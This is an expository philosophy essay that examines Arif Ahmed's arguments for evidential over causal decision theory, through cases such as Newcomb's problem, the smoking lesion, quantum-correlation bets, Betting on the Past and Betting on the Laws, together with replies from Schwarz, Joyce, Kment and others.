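# Arif Ahmed's critique of causal decision theory and defence of evidential decision theory

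## What do the two theories say, and what is Ahmed trying to show?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what will result. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are rival rules for making such choices. Under CDT, she should pick the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed her beliefs about whatever she cannot affect. Under EDT, she should pick the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it, which is roughly the act she would be most glad to learn she is about to perform. The two rules pick the same act in most everyday choices, but they can differ when an act is evidence of something it does nothing to cause.

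Arif Ahmed argues, against most philosophers, that a rational agent does not need to know what her acts cause. He taught philosophy at the University of Cambridge when he wrote on the subject. His main statement of the view is *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which grew partly out of journal papers from the same years. A short later book, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), restates the view more simply.

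### Credence and expected value

Both rules use how much the agent wants each outcome and her credence, or degree of belief, in it on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahmed illustrates the arithmetic with a bet on one of two racehorses. He has credence 0.75 that Red Cadeaux will win and 0.25 that Dunaden will. A winning bet is worth 8 to him on Red Cadeaux and 10 on Dunaden, and a losing bet is worth 0. The expected value of a bet is the sum of each outcome's value times his credence in it, which is 8 × 0.75 = 6 for Red Cadeaux and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for Dunaden. He should therefore back Red Cadeaux. EDT and CDT agree about this because a one-dollar bet neither affects the race nor is evidence about which horse will win.

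To state the difference in general one needs a list of the ways things might stand, independently of what the agent does. David Lewis, whose version of CDT is Ahmed's main target, used what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full account of what effect, if any, each of the agent's present options would have on everything that matters to her. "If I take the umbrella I stay dry, and if I leave it I get wet" is a fragment of one. The agent cannot affect which K is true, but each K records what her acts would bring about. Write v(A,K) for the value to her of doing A when K is true. Then EDT ranks acts by

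V(A) = Σ P(K|A) · v(A,K)

and CDT ranks them by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · v(A,K).

The two theories differ only in the weight they give each hypothesis. EDT uses the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she does A, P(K|A), and CDT uses her unconditional credence in K, P(K). If doing A would give her no evidence about which K is true, these credences are equal and the two scores are the same. An earlier version of CDT, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, instead uses credences in counterfactuals ("if I were to do A, S would be so"). Weirich (2015), reviewing *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, notes that Ahmed's criticisms apply to this version too.

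### Newcomb's problem and the dispute over dominance

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent who knows the whole setup may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

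| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and measure value in dollars. The agent's credence that the million is there is 0.99 conditional on one-boxing, so V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It is 0.01 conditional on two-boxing, so V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $979,000. For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the million is there before she decides. Then U(one box) = $1,000,000p, and U(two boxes) = $1,000,000p + $1,000. CDT therefore favours two-boxing by $1,000, whatever p is.

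The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is only modestly accurate. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe a version in which the visible box holds $50, the closed box holds $1,000 or nothing, and the prediction comes from a personality test that is right 60% of the time. One-boxing then has an evidential value of $600 and two-boxing $450, but CDT still ranks two-boxing higher, by $50.

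Two-boxers usually defend their choice by appeal to dominance, the principle that one should choose an act over another if it does better in every possible state. The principle needs a restriction, as the example of someone deciding whether to have a flu jab shows. If she will catch flu this winter, she would rather not have had the jab as well, and if she won't, she would also rather have skipped it. So, by dominance, she should skip it. This argument is bad because whether she catches flu is not independent of whether she has the jab.

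Causalists hold that dominance reasoning requires states to be causally independent of the act. Their rule, causal dominance, is to choose an act that does better than its rival in every state, where the states are ones you cannot affect. Weirich reports that Ahmed requires evidential independence instead, so that dominance reasoning is legitimate only where the act is no evidence about the state. The flu argument meets neither requirement. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but evidentially dependent on it, so the causalist's principle applies and Ahmed's does not. Each side's version of the principle presupposes its verdict on the boxes, and Weirich concludes that dominance cannot decide the case for two-boxing.

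Not all two-boxers accept the causal principle either. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to it and defend two-boxing from a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

### The plan of the 2014 book

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, so Ahmed needs another way to decide between the theories. His book opens with the sentence "Causality is a pointless superstition", but he then grants that there are causal relations and asks what use an agent has for beliefs about them. EDT uses only the agent's credences and values, while CDT also needs a division of the possibilities according to what depends causally on what. This extra causal information is justified only if it leads to better choices in at least some cases. If the two theories never recommend different choices in realistic cases, we should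 prefer EDT because it is simpler. If they do, we have to look at which theory leads to better choices.

Ahmed spends most of the book looking for cases where the two theories might differ. The fourth chapter covers realistic cases from medicine, economics and psychology. The fifth is about agents who believe in determinism and contains his best-known cases, Betting on the Past and Betting on the Laws. The sixth covers quantum mechanics, and the seventh returns to Newcomb's problem, where Ahmed endorses the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer. In the final chapter he attacks Frank Ramsey's idea that a deliberating agent must treat the acts she is contemplating as no evidence about the past, which might have let causalists reconcile the two theories.

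Wolfgang Schwarz, a defender of CDT, thinks the appeal to simplicity achieves less than it seems to, as he explains in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, his notes on Ahmed's book. Ahmed starts from a ranking of propositions by how welcome it would be to learn them. Given that ranking, EDT takes one line to state: choose the option you rank highest. CDT then looks laborious, because the agent must work out values for very detailed hypotheses about chances. But one could instead rank propositions by how good it would be if they were true, as the causalist James Joyce does. CDT would then take one line, and the evidential scores would need the detailed calculation. Schwarz calls this a tie, though he grants that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts that in its favour.

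Schwarz also denies that CDT rests on a special metaphysics of causation. He prefers to formulate it in terms of what would be the case, or would be likely to be the case, if the agent were to choose a given option. A rough account of how to evaluate such suppositions may use causal notions, but he doubts that a better account would need them, and they certainly don't have to be primitive ingredients of the world. This seems right, and it does little damage to Ahmed's argument, since, as Schwarz himself says, the book relies mostly on its cases.

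In an early chapter, Ahmed argues against amending CDT to deal with apparent counterexamples. One comes from the philosopher Andy Egan, who imagined a button that kills all psychopaths. An agent wants psychopaths gone and is confident that she is not one, so according to CDT she should press it. But only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Some causalists reply that her final choice should also take account of how good pressing would look given that she presses. Ahmed answers by adding a second button, which does the same thing with a small extra drawback, but pressing it is no sign of psychopathy. CDT ranks pressing the second button above doing nothing, and pressing the first above pressing the second, because the first has the same effect without the drawback. If preferences must be transitive, the agent has to prefer pressing the first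 button to doing nothing after all. Weirich thinks a causalist can resist this argument, because changing which options are available may change the grounds for preferring one to another, and then transitivity does not apply across the three choices.

The 2021 book is less combative. It summarises EDT as the advice "Do what you most want to learn that you will do" and is mostly about what follows from that advice. The advice reflects a view of agents that also runs through the earlier book. On this view, a person's decision-making is as open to outside influence as her digestion, and she has no reason to treat her choices as interventions from outside the world that shaped her.

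### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion is the standard candidate for an ordinary case in which EDT gives bad advice. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion (in some versions a gene) tends to cause both, and that smoking itself does no harm. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking and very much prefers not having cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke. But smoking seems to be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT appears to advise her to abstain.

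Ahmed's answer is the tickle defence. Suppose cancer is worth −100 to Susan and smoking +1, and her credence in cancer is 0.4 if she smokes and 0.1 if she does not. Then V(smoke) = −39 and V(abstain) = −10. But the lesion plausibly makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and Susan can tell whether she has a craving before she decides. If she has one, her credence in cancer rises to, say, 0.5. Her act then gives her no further evidence about cancer, because the lesion influences it only through the craving she has already noticed. Her credence therefore stays at 0.5 whether or not she smokes, so V(smoke) = −49 and V(abstain) = −50. If she notices no craving, her credence in cancer falls by the same amount for both acts. Either way, smoking comes out one point ahead, and EDT agrees with CDT.

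The argument assumes that the common cause works only through the agent's desires and beliefs, and that she knows those desires and beliefs well enough. It can fail if either assumption is false. Schwarz discusses both in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Against the first, Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Ahmed replies that the agent's real option is then trying to smoke, which is no sign of the gene, and Schwarz accepts this. A lesion that altered how people reason about decisions would be harder to deal with. Even if Susan knew her desires, she would not know where her reasoning would lead, so her choice could still give her evidence about whether she has the lesion.

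Schwarz worries more about the second premise. Decision theory requires an agent to choose what is best by her actual beliefs and desires, whether or not she knows what they are. In his example, carriers of a gene have such a strong desire to smoke that they prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, so they all smoke. Non-carriers have a weak desire at most. The agent is a non-carrier but does not know it. Since no carrier abstains, abstaining would be excellent news, so she should abstain according to EDT but smoke according to CDT.

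Ahmed has a fallback argument that needs a weaker premise about self-knowledge. Suppose Susan knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and knows that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then abstaining shows only that she is moved by such reasons, which has no bearing on the lesion, so smoking was not worse news after all. Schwarz's agent escapes this argument because she does not know whether smoking is bad news by her own lights. One may doubt that anybody could fail to notice so strong a desire. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, though he points out that in many psychological theories people act on desires they are unaware of. For the ordinary smoker, the tickle defence looks sound to me, because she has already felt the craving and learns little more from lighting the cigarette.

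### Prisoners who resemble each other

Ahmed does accept one realistic case where the two theories disagree, a form of the prisoners' dilemma. Alice and Bob sit facing away from each other, each with $1,000 in reach. Each may take or leave their $1,000, and will receive $1 million if and only if the other leaves theirs. Neither can influence the other. For Alice this is Newcomb's problem with Bob in place of the predictor, as Lewis observed in 1979.

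Suppose Alice thinks Bob is like her, and let q be her credence that he will choose as she does, whichever option she chooses. Leaving the money has an evidential value of $1,000,000q, and taking it has a value of $1,000,000(1 − q) + $1,000. Under EDT, she should therefore cooperate by leaving the money when q is above 0.5005. At q = 0.6, for example, leaving it is worth $600,000 and taking it $401,000. Under CDT, she should take the $1,000 whatever the value of q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains why, using the case of twins. Because the players are isolated, the causal probability that one player cooperates if the other does is just the probability that the first player cooperates anyway.

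The case requires only that the resemblance between Alice and Bob beat a coin toss by a twentieth of a percentage point, and people do tend to treat their own choices as a guide to what others will choose. The tickle defence does not remove the disagreement, because Alice may know her desires perfectly and still learn something from her choice if what she shares with Bob is a way of reasoning about such problems. The case therefore gives Ahmed part of what he needs by showing that the theories can disagree in a realistic situation, but it does not show which of them is right. Schwarz says of the realistic cases that neither cooperation nor defection is obviously mistaken.

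Schwarz also thinks Newcomb's original problem is more realistic than Ahmed allows. An experimenter could give someone a drug that blocks new memories for a few minutes, then offer her a clear box containing $10 and a closed box containing $1,000 or nothing, with any winnings going to charity. The experimenter would tell her that the closed box's contents depend on what she chose under the same drug yesterday. This need not be true, as long as she believes it. Schwarz expects many people could reasonably have a credence above 0.8 in such a story.

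### Bets on paired quantum measurements

Ahmed uses a case from physics in which the frequencies are not in doubt. A source sends one of two entangled particles to each of two distant receivers. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and shows "yes" or "no". The readings always match when the two switches are on the same setting, and match 25% of the time when they are on different settings. Quantum mechanics predicts these figures, and experiments have confirmed correlations of this kind.

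The agent chooses a pair of different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3) and then bets on whether the readings will be like or unlike. A winning bet on unlike readings pays $1, and a winning bet on like readings pays $2. The expected payoff is 0.75 × $1 = $0.75 for a bet on unlike readings and 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 for a bet on like readings, so she should bet on unlike readings, as EDT tells her to. Ahmed argues that CDT instead endorses a bet on like readings. He developed the argument at greater length with the philosopher Adam Caulton in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014).

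Suppose the agent believes that nothing at either receiver causally influences the other. Ahmed infers that, by the chances that matter to CDT, the reading on each receiver is independent of both the reading and the setting on the other. Put both switches on the same setting, and let x and y be the chances of "yes" at the two receivers. Since the readings always match, xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1, so x and y are both 1 or both 0. At each of the three settings, the reading is therefore already certain to be "yes" or certain to be "no". With three settings and only two possible readings, at least two settings must share a reading. So on every hypothesis the agent entertains, at least one of the three pairs of different settings is certain to give the same reading on both receivers, and her credences that the readings will match for each pair add up to at least 1.

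If she thinks the pairs equally good, her credence in like readings is at least 1/3 for each pair. The $2 bet is then worth at least $0.67 to her, and the $1 bet at most $0.67. If she favours some pairs over others, the best $2 bet is still at least as good as any $1 bet. So according to CDT, a $2 bet on like readings is always acceptable, yet over a long run it pays an average of 25 cents less per bet than the $1 bet.

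One objection is that this conflict depends on denying any causal link between the two devices. If the agent thinks that one measurement influences the other, CDT takes the influence into account and the conflict disappears. Ahmed and Caulton accept this. By their count, the conflict arises on three of eight possible hypotheses about the experiment, those that treat some correlation as brute and uncaused. It does not arise on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. But they add that, given suitable payoffs, any credence above zero in one of the three is enough. For example, an agent with a credence of only 0.1 in the absence of a causal link would find some bet on like readings acceptable if the prize were $2.90, though its average return would still be below that of the $1 bet.

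Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, had already argued that CDT can require bets against quantum mechanics. Ahmed and Caulton reject his argument for this. They think he treats both players' choices in his two-player game as acts, when each player should count the other's choice as part of the state of the world.

A deeper objection is that causal isolation does not justify assuming independent chances. The argument above implies that the readings should match at least a third of the time on average across the three pairs, but they match only a quarter of the time. This is a version of the result that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964, and physicists take it to show that at least one of the assumptions behind the calculation is false. In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* Schwarz asks why a causalist should adopt chances that the experiments refute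 when she could use the ones from quantum mechanics. If she uses the quantum chances, the bets are worth $0.75 and $0.50 under CDT, the same as under EDT.

Ahmed and Caulton anticipate this objection. They say CDT should be applied using the tendency of a setting to promote a reading in the particular case, and that these single-case chances may vary from run to run without matching long-run frequencies. They compare this to Newcomb's problem, where the causalist also sets aside a long-run correlation. Koberinski and colleagues reply that variation does not help. If the chances in every run satisfy Bell's restriction, so does any average of them, as long as the runs with a given pair of settings are a fair sample. But the observed frequencies violate the restriction. They add that the case is not a Newcomb problem, because the agent's bet neither affects the readings nor provides evidence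 about them.

If the two readings are simply correlated, by law and without a cause, this reply seems correct, because nothing in CDT forbids an agent from believing in the correlation.

Koberinski and colleagues defend CDT by saying that it tracks physical dependencies in general, whether or not they are causal. This defence raises a difficulty under determinism, because the laws of nature then also connect an agent's present act to the remote past, which she cannot affect. A causalist who counts lawful connections in the laboratory has to explain why this one should not count when the agent chooses. In Betting on the Past, the causalist faces that question with money at stake.

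## Why does Ahmed think that causal decision theory loses a bet on the past?

Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, P, written on it. He offers Alice a choice of two bets on P. With Bet 1, she wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. With Bet 2, she wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
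| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Before Alice chooses, Bob reads P aloud from the slip. P is the claim that the past was bound to make her take Bet 2. Alice believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she is free to take either bet.

This case is called Betting on the Past. Ahmed circulated it in 2010 in a draft titled *Causal Decision Theory is false*, then published it in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014) and in chapter 5 of his book.

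Let p be Alice's credence in P before she chooses. Under CDT she uses the same p to evaluate both bets, because she cannot affect the past:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

If she is 90% confident that she will take Bet 2, so that p = 0.9, Bet 1 is worth $8.90 and Bet 2 is worth −$0.10. If p = 0.1, they are worth $0.10 and −$8.90. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever p is.

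EDT uses Alice's credence in P conditional on each bet. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. So V(Bet 1) = −1 and V(Bet 2) = 1. Alice can work this out in advance, but under CDT she should still take Bet 1, which she is certain to lose, over Bet 2, which she is certain to win.

The example works even if the agent is not certain that determinism is true. If r is her credence that P's truth matches her choice, whichever bet she takes, Bet 1 has an evidential value of 10 − 11r and Bet 2 has 11r − 10. Bet 2 has the higher value as long as r is above 10/11, or about 91%.

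### From the bet to the conclusion

Ahmed's argument has three premises: if CDT is true, it gives Alice correct advice; CDT advises her to take Bet 1 (the descriptive premise); and the correct advice is to take Bet 2 (the normative premise). Together they imply that CDT is false.

Ahmed's argument relies on soft determinism, the view that an act can be both determined and free. Determinism ties P to Alice's choice, so that she cannot take Bet 1 while P is true. Her choice must also be free, so that a theory of rational choice has to cover it. Ahmed needs "free" to mean only that there is some point in her deliberating, and that CDT should therefore tell her what to do.

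The descriptive premise rests on how causalists understand counterfactuals. On Lewis's account, what would have happened if Alice had chosen differently depends on possible worlds whose history matches the actual one until shortly before her choice. If the laws are deterministic, she can choose differently in such a world only if a small violation of those laws occurs, perhaps the firing of one extra neuron. Lewis called this a miracle. The distant past is the same in all these worlds, so if P is true, it would still have been true had she taken Bet 1, and if P is false, it would still have been false had she taken Bet 2. That is why p appears in both calculations. Ahmed adds that the details of Lewis's account hardly matter, since any theory worth calling causal will respect causal dominance.

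Alice is certain that she won't win $10 or lose $10. Ahmed agrees that it is sensible to delete those two cells from the table and see the choice as one between losing $1 and winning $1, but he denies that a causalist can do this. Before she decides, Alice gives some credence to P, and under CDT she must use that same credence as the weight for winning $10 on Bet 1, so she can't delete that cell without giving up the theory.

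Ahmed gives a similar answer to philosophers who define a cause as anything an agent can use to control something else. On that definition, Alice may count as influencing the past, and CDT would then favour Bet 2. But if determinism is true, the definition would also make all our acts causes of the events that caused them. Ahmed doubts that such a theory is still about causation. He says that anyone who accepts it may take his argument to show that if CDT is true, everything we do affects the distant past.

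Ahmed defends the normative premise mainly by appealing to how obvious it seems. Everyone in Alice's position who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and could have known it beforehand, and a bookmaker could repeat the offer for as long as she kept accepting. He also points out that, in the worlds a causalist considers, Bet 1 pays $10 if the laws of nature break down at about the time of Alice's choice and loses $1 if they hold, while Bet 2 pays $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they break down. Taking Bet 1 is therefore, in effect, betting a dollar against the laws of nature, which Alice is certain will hold.

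A committed causalist can resist the redescription. Alice is certain that the laws will hold, but on Lewis's account she is not certain that they would have held if she had chosen differently, and CDT uses the second kind of belief. Ahmed thinks CDT is wrong to use it. Suppose an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should ignore the 95% and back Nadal. Ahmed thinks CDT makes the same mistake as someone who backs Federer, because it compares the bets' results across a range of merely possible worlds when Alice already knows the result of each bet in the actual one.

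### What P has to say

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that the story as Bob tells it is not a problem for CDT. His first objection concerns P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. P entails that she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. If someone who took Bet 2 had taken Bet 1 instead, the past would surely not have been such as to cause her to take Bet 2. On this loose reading, P is partly about what Alice does now, so it is within her control, and CDT, like EDT, recommends Bet 2.

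Ahmed calls the loose version approximate and replaces it. Alice now accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Let L be a named system of deterministic laws that she is almost certain is true. P is now the proposition that the state of the world at some moment long ago, together with L, entails that Alice lowers her hand now. P does not mention causation or betting, and it does not entail that she lowers her hand, because L might be false. If the world was once in such a state but one of the laws in L later failed, P would be true and Alice might still raise her hand. So nothing she does now affects whether P is true.

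It matters that P names the laws, because this avoids an ambiguity. The 2014 article refers instead to the laws of the actual world, and Schwarz thinks this phrase brings back the original difficulty. He compares it to a bet that everything is just as it actually is, which seems impossible to lose. But if you take that bet, then had you bet the other way, something would have been different from how it actually is, so you would have won that bet too. If the opposite bet paid more, CDT would seem to advise you to bet against a logical truth. However, "actually" can refer to whichever world we are considering, which makes the bet safe, or only to this one, which usually makes it a terrible bet because you would need to know exactly which world you are in. People naturally read "actual" in the first sense in the article's version of P, and P is then something Alice controls.

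Schwarz's second objection is about how the bet is settled, since Bob cannot inspect the state of the world ten thousand years ago. Ahmed suggests at first that Bob could watch Alice's hand, and infer that P is true if she lowers it and false if she raises it. But then her winnings depend on her hand, which she controls, and not on the past, so CDT again recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed answers by removing Bob from the example. Suppose Alice simply cares whether P is true, as someone might care about any other fact of ancient history, and also likes raising her hand. If P's truth is worth 11 to her and raising her hand is worth 9, subtracting 10 from every total gives the original payoffs in the table at the start of this section. CDT now recommends raising her hand, since that gains her 9 whether or not P is true. But if she raises it, she can be almost certain that P is false, and she cares more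 about P than about raising her hand.

This version is a fair test of CDT, but it is much less compelling, because no bookmaker is taking her money and it is hard to know what somebody with such strange preferences ought to do. Ahmed reports that everybody he tried the bets on, in philosophy seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causalists, who insisted that CDT must somehow recommend it too. If Schwarz is right, the causalists had a point, since they were judging a bet that Bob offers and pays out.

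Some philosophers still have the intuition when the case is stated more strictly. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, uses a proposition about the remote past and a named system of laws, and finds the causalist's choice absurd. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, calls the choice self-undermining, because it is like betting that you are not taking that very bet. But both still describe the case as a bet with money at stake. Schwarz has no strong intuition about the version without Bob, though he leans towards raising the hand.

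### Accepting Bet 1

Schwarz leans this way because he thinks the strict version is Newcomb's problem again, with P in effect a prediction that Alice will lower her hand. It would be good news if the past contained that prediction, but she controls only whether she gets the smaller good of raising her hand. Weirich gives the same reply to the original bets, which he compares to a Newcomb problem with a predictor who never errs. If Alice takes Bet 1, that is evidence that P is false and that she will lose a dollar. But given that P is false, she would have lost ten if she had taken Bet 2. A causalist who takes both boxes from a perfect predictor reasons the same way about her $1,000.

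Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, explains why it is hard for a causalist to accept the causal dominance argument in Newcomb's problem but reject it in Betting on the Past. Two-boxing rests on causal dominance, and the strict version of Betting on the Past meets the conditions of that principle as fully as Newcomb's problem does.

Ahmed has two answers to the comparison with Newcomb's problem. The first is that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from a perfect predictor, while hardly anyone would take Bet 1. As we have seen, this answer is weaker for the strict version. The second is that his case is more realistic. Only a "space cadet", a phrase Ahmed borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, could believe that a supernatural being had predicted his next act, so perhaps bad advice to such a person does not matter. But "some of my best friends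 are soft determinists", Ahmed writes, and a decision theory ought to give them good advice. This is a real advantage of the case, though a smaller one in the strict version, whose heroine has sensible beliefs but cares a great deal about the exact physical state of the world thousands of years ago.

A better reason for distinguishing the cases comes from another argument for two-boxing, which Kment discusses. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever it was, so you should take both now. Similarly, if Alice learned only whether P was true, she would still prefer Bet 1. But if she learned everything outside her influence, including the laws, she would know which bet she was going to take, and that taking the other was incompatible with what she had learned. Kment doubts that someone with this information could assign any value to the act that it rules out.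 If he is right, Alice cannot justify taking Bet 1 by saying that she would prefer it if she had all this information. Her case then lacks one of the considerations that make two-boxing attractive in the ordinary Newcomb problem, although this does not refute the dominance argument.

### Joyce's reply

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce, a leading causalist, denies that the case is a genuine Newcomb problem, the kind to which dominance reasoning applies. Elga explains that Joyce looks for a set of states that could represent Alice's decision, and considers the four combinations of P and L.

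| | P true, L true | P false, L true | P true, L false | P false, L false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | impossible | loses $1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | impossible | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If L is true, each state is compatible with only one of the bets, so we cannot compare the bets within any state. Joyce rejects these states because they depend on the agent's options, whereas a causalist's decision table should use states that are independent of them.

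According to Kment, Joyce infers that if L is true, Alice is not really facing a choice, so she should deliberate as if L were false. Only the last two columns then matter, and Bet 1 is $9 better in both. Joyce thus defends the verdict that Ahmed calls irrational, but by setting aside the possibility that Alice thinks almost certain. McNamara reports from conversation that Joyce does not think certainty about determinism prevents an agent from seeing herself as free. Joyce thinks the trouble is specific to certain decision problems, including this one.

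Kment has several doubts about this. The past and the laws might determine what Alice does by determining that she genuinely decides to do it. It is also unclear what to say about an agent who is certain of determinism, since she has no other possibilities to consider. His strongest objection uses a different bet. Suppose you are very confident of determinism and must bet for or against it. A bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you should ignore the possibilities in which your act is determined, you should bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. That can't be right, and it counts heavily against any general rule of deliberating as if one's act were undetermined.

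Ahmed's broader objection to such replies is that if CDT does not apply to agents whose acts are determined, then any evidence for determinism is evidence that CDT does not apply to us. But people want a decision theory for the choices they actually face, whether or not physics shows that those choices are determined.

He also offers a version without determinism. Let Q be a claim about the distant past, and suppose the laws are such that Alice's credence in Q should be 20% if she does act A and 80% if she does act B. Act A wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while B wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT favours A by $2 whatever her credence in Q. But the expected value of A, given that she does it, is −$0.20, and that of B, given that she does it, is +$0.20. Ahmed concludes that a causalist cannot escape by giving up determinism. But this version is very close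 to an ordinary Newcomb problem, with the past in the role of a predictor that is 80% accurate. Either act might win or lose, so it lacks the sure loss that made Bet 1 look irrational, and a two-boxer will choose A.

### Perfect and nearly perfect predictors

Betting on the Past alone does not rule out a compromise. In his book, Ahmed contrasts causal dominance with a principle he calls nomological dominance, which allows dominance reasoning only when the laws of nature do not tie which state obtains to which option the agent takes. Betting on the Past fails this condition, because if L is true, Alice cannot take Bet 1 while P is true. But in a Newcomb problem where the predictor sometimes errs, the laws may well allow either choice with either content of the box. One could therefore take Bet 2, take one box when the laws guarantee that the predictor is right, and still take both boxes when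 the predictor is right 99% of the time.

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor as a special case. He accepts that doing so is tempting, but attributes the temptation to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

Treating a perfect predictor as a special case would be odd. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, a difference of $999,000. If the predictor errs once in a million times, the difference in evidential value falls by $2. Someone who one-boxes in the first case because of the $999,000 difference, but two-boxes in the second, reverses her choice because of a one-in-a-million chance of error.

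Kment accepts a break of this kind but puts it in a different place. On his view, the break depends on whether facts beyond the agent's influence determine her act, not on whether the predictor is certain to be right. Suppose you think the predictor is 99% reliable and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. As long as you are certain that the past leaves your act even slightly open, his theory values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. These values stay the same as you come to think that the past gives one of the acts a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Once you are certain that the past determines your act, the value of taking one box jumps to $990,000 and the value of taking both drops to $11,000.

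Kment replies that we should expect a jump, because we should evaluate an act on the assumption that the facts beyond our influence allow it. If those facts always leave both acts open, this assumption gives us no information about the box. If they determine our act, assuming that they allow an act implies that we will perform it, and we can infer what the predictor probably foresaw. This reply is consistent and explains the jump. But it will persuade only someone who already thinks that an act with a chance of one in ten thousand is open in a way that matters, and Ahmed's point is that so small a difference should not matter so much.

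If Ahmed is right, a causalist cannot choose Bet 2 and still take both boxes from a fallible predictor. Someone who is sure about Bet 2 should therefore become a one-boxer, while someone who is surer about two-boxing should follow Weirich and accept Bet 1. The choice depends on how strong the original intuition remains in the strict version of the case, where it seems too weak to persuade a convinced two-boxer.

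### Choosing between whole histories

The argument relies on a view of what an agent is choosing between. We usually think of a decision as a choice between several possible futures that share one past. As Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, this view has a problem if the laws are deterministic. Alice controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they entail what she will do, so we cannot hold both fixed and still imagine her choosing differently. Lewis keeps the single past and allows the laws to be broken.

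Ahmed holds the laws of nature fixed but lets the past differ between Alice's options. He thinks she should see herself as choosing between "roads that were separate all along". P was always true on the road where she lowers her hand and always false on the road where she raises it, so her choice does not change the past.

Schwarz has some sympathy with a complaint against any view on which Alice should lower her hand for the sake of P. Lowering it would not make P true or bring about anything good, so it is hard to see what is good about the act. Ahmed thinks this complaint simply assumes that an act is good only through its effects. In his view, two worlds in which an agent acts differently always differ in their pasts too, usually in microscopic ways that nobody cares about. Alice happens to care about the difference in her case, so she has a reason to prefer the world in which she lowers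 her hand.

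## Can a causal theory handle bets on both the past and the laws of nature?

A causalist who accepts Bet 1 can say that the bet on the past is just Newcomb's problem again. That reply doesn't help with Betting on the Laws, the case Ahmed published in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) present the case using a scientist who is finishing a paper. Suppose the scientist, Alice, has a credence of 0.98 in L, a named system of deterministic laws, based on her experiments. She must end the paper by either affirming or denying L, and she cares only about stating the truth.

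| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Alice should obviously affirm L. She can't affect whether it is true. Her choice is also no evidence about it, so under EDT affirming is worth 0.98 and denying is worth 0.02.

### Why causal decision theory lets her deny L

Under the counterfactual version of CDT, the value of affirming L is Alice's credence that she would win if she affirmed it, and likewise for denying it. On Lewis's account, if she had chosen differently, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have occurred just before her choice.

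But L is the claim that certain laws hold without exception, so even a small miracle makes it false. Suppose Alice thinks she is as likely to affirm L as to deny it.

| What is actually the case | Credence | Would she win by affirming? | Would she win by denying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.49 | No | No |
| L is false, and would be whatever she did | 0.02 | No | Yes |

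If L is true and she affirms it, she wins. If she had denied it instead, a miracle would have made L false, so she would still have won. If L is true and she denies it, she loses, and she would also have lost by affirming it, because a miracle would again have made L false. Her confidence in L therefore adds equally to the scores of both options, while her 2% doubt adds only to the score for denying, which is 0.51 against 0.49 for affirming.

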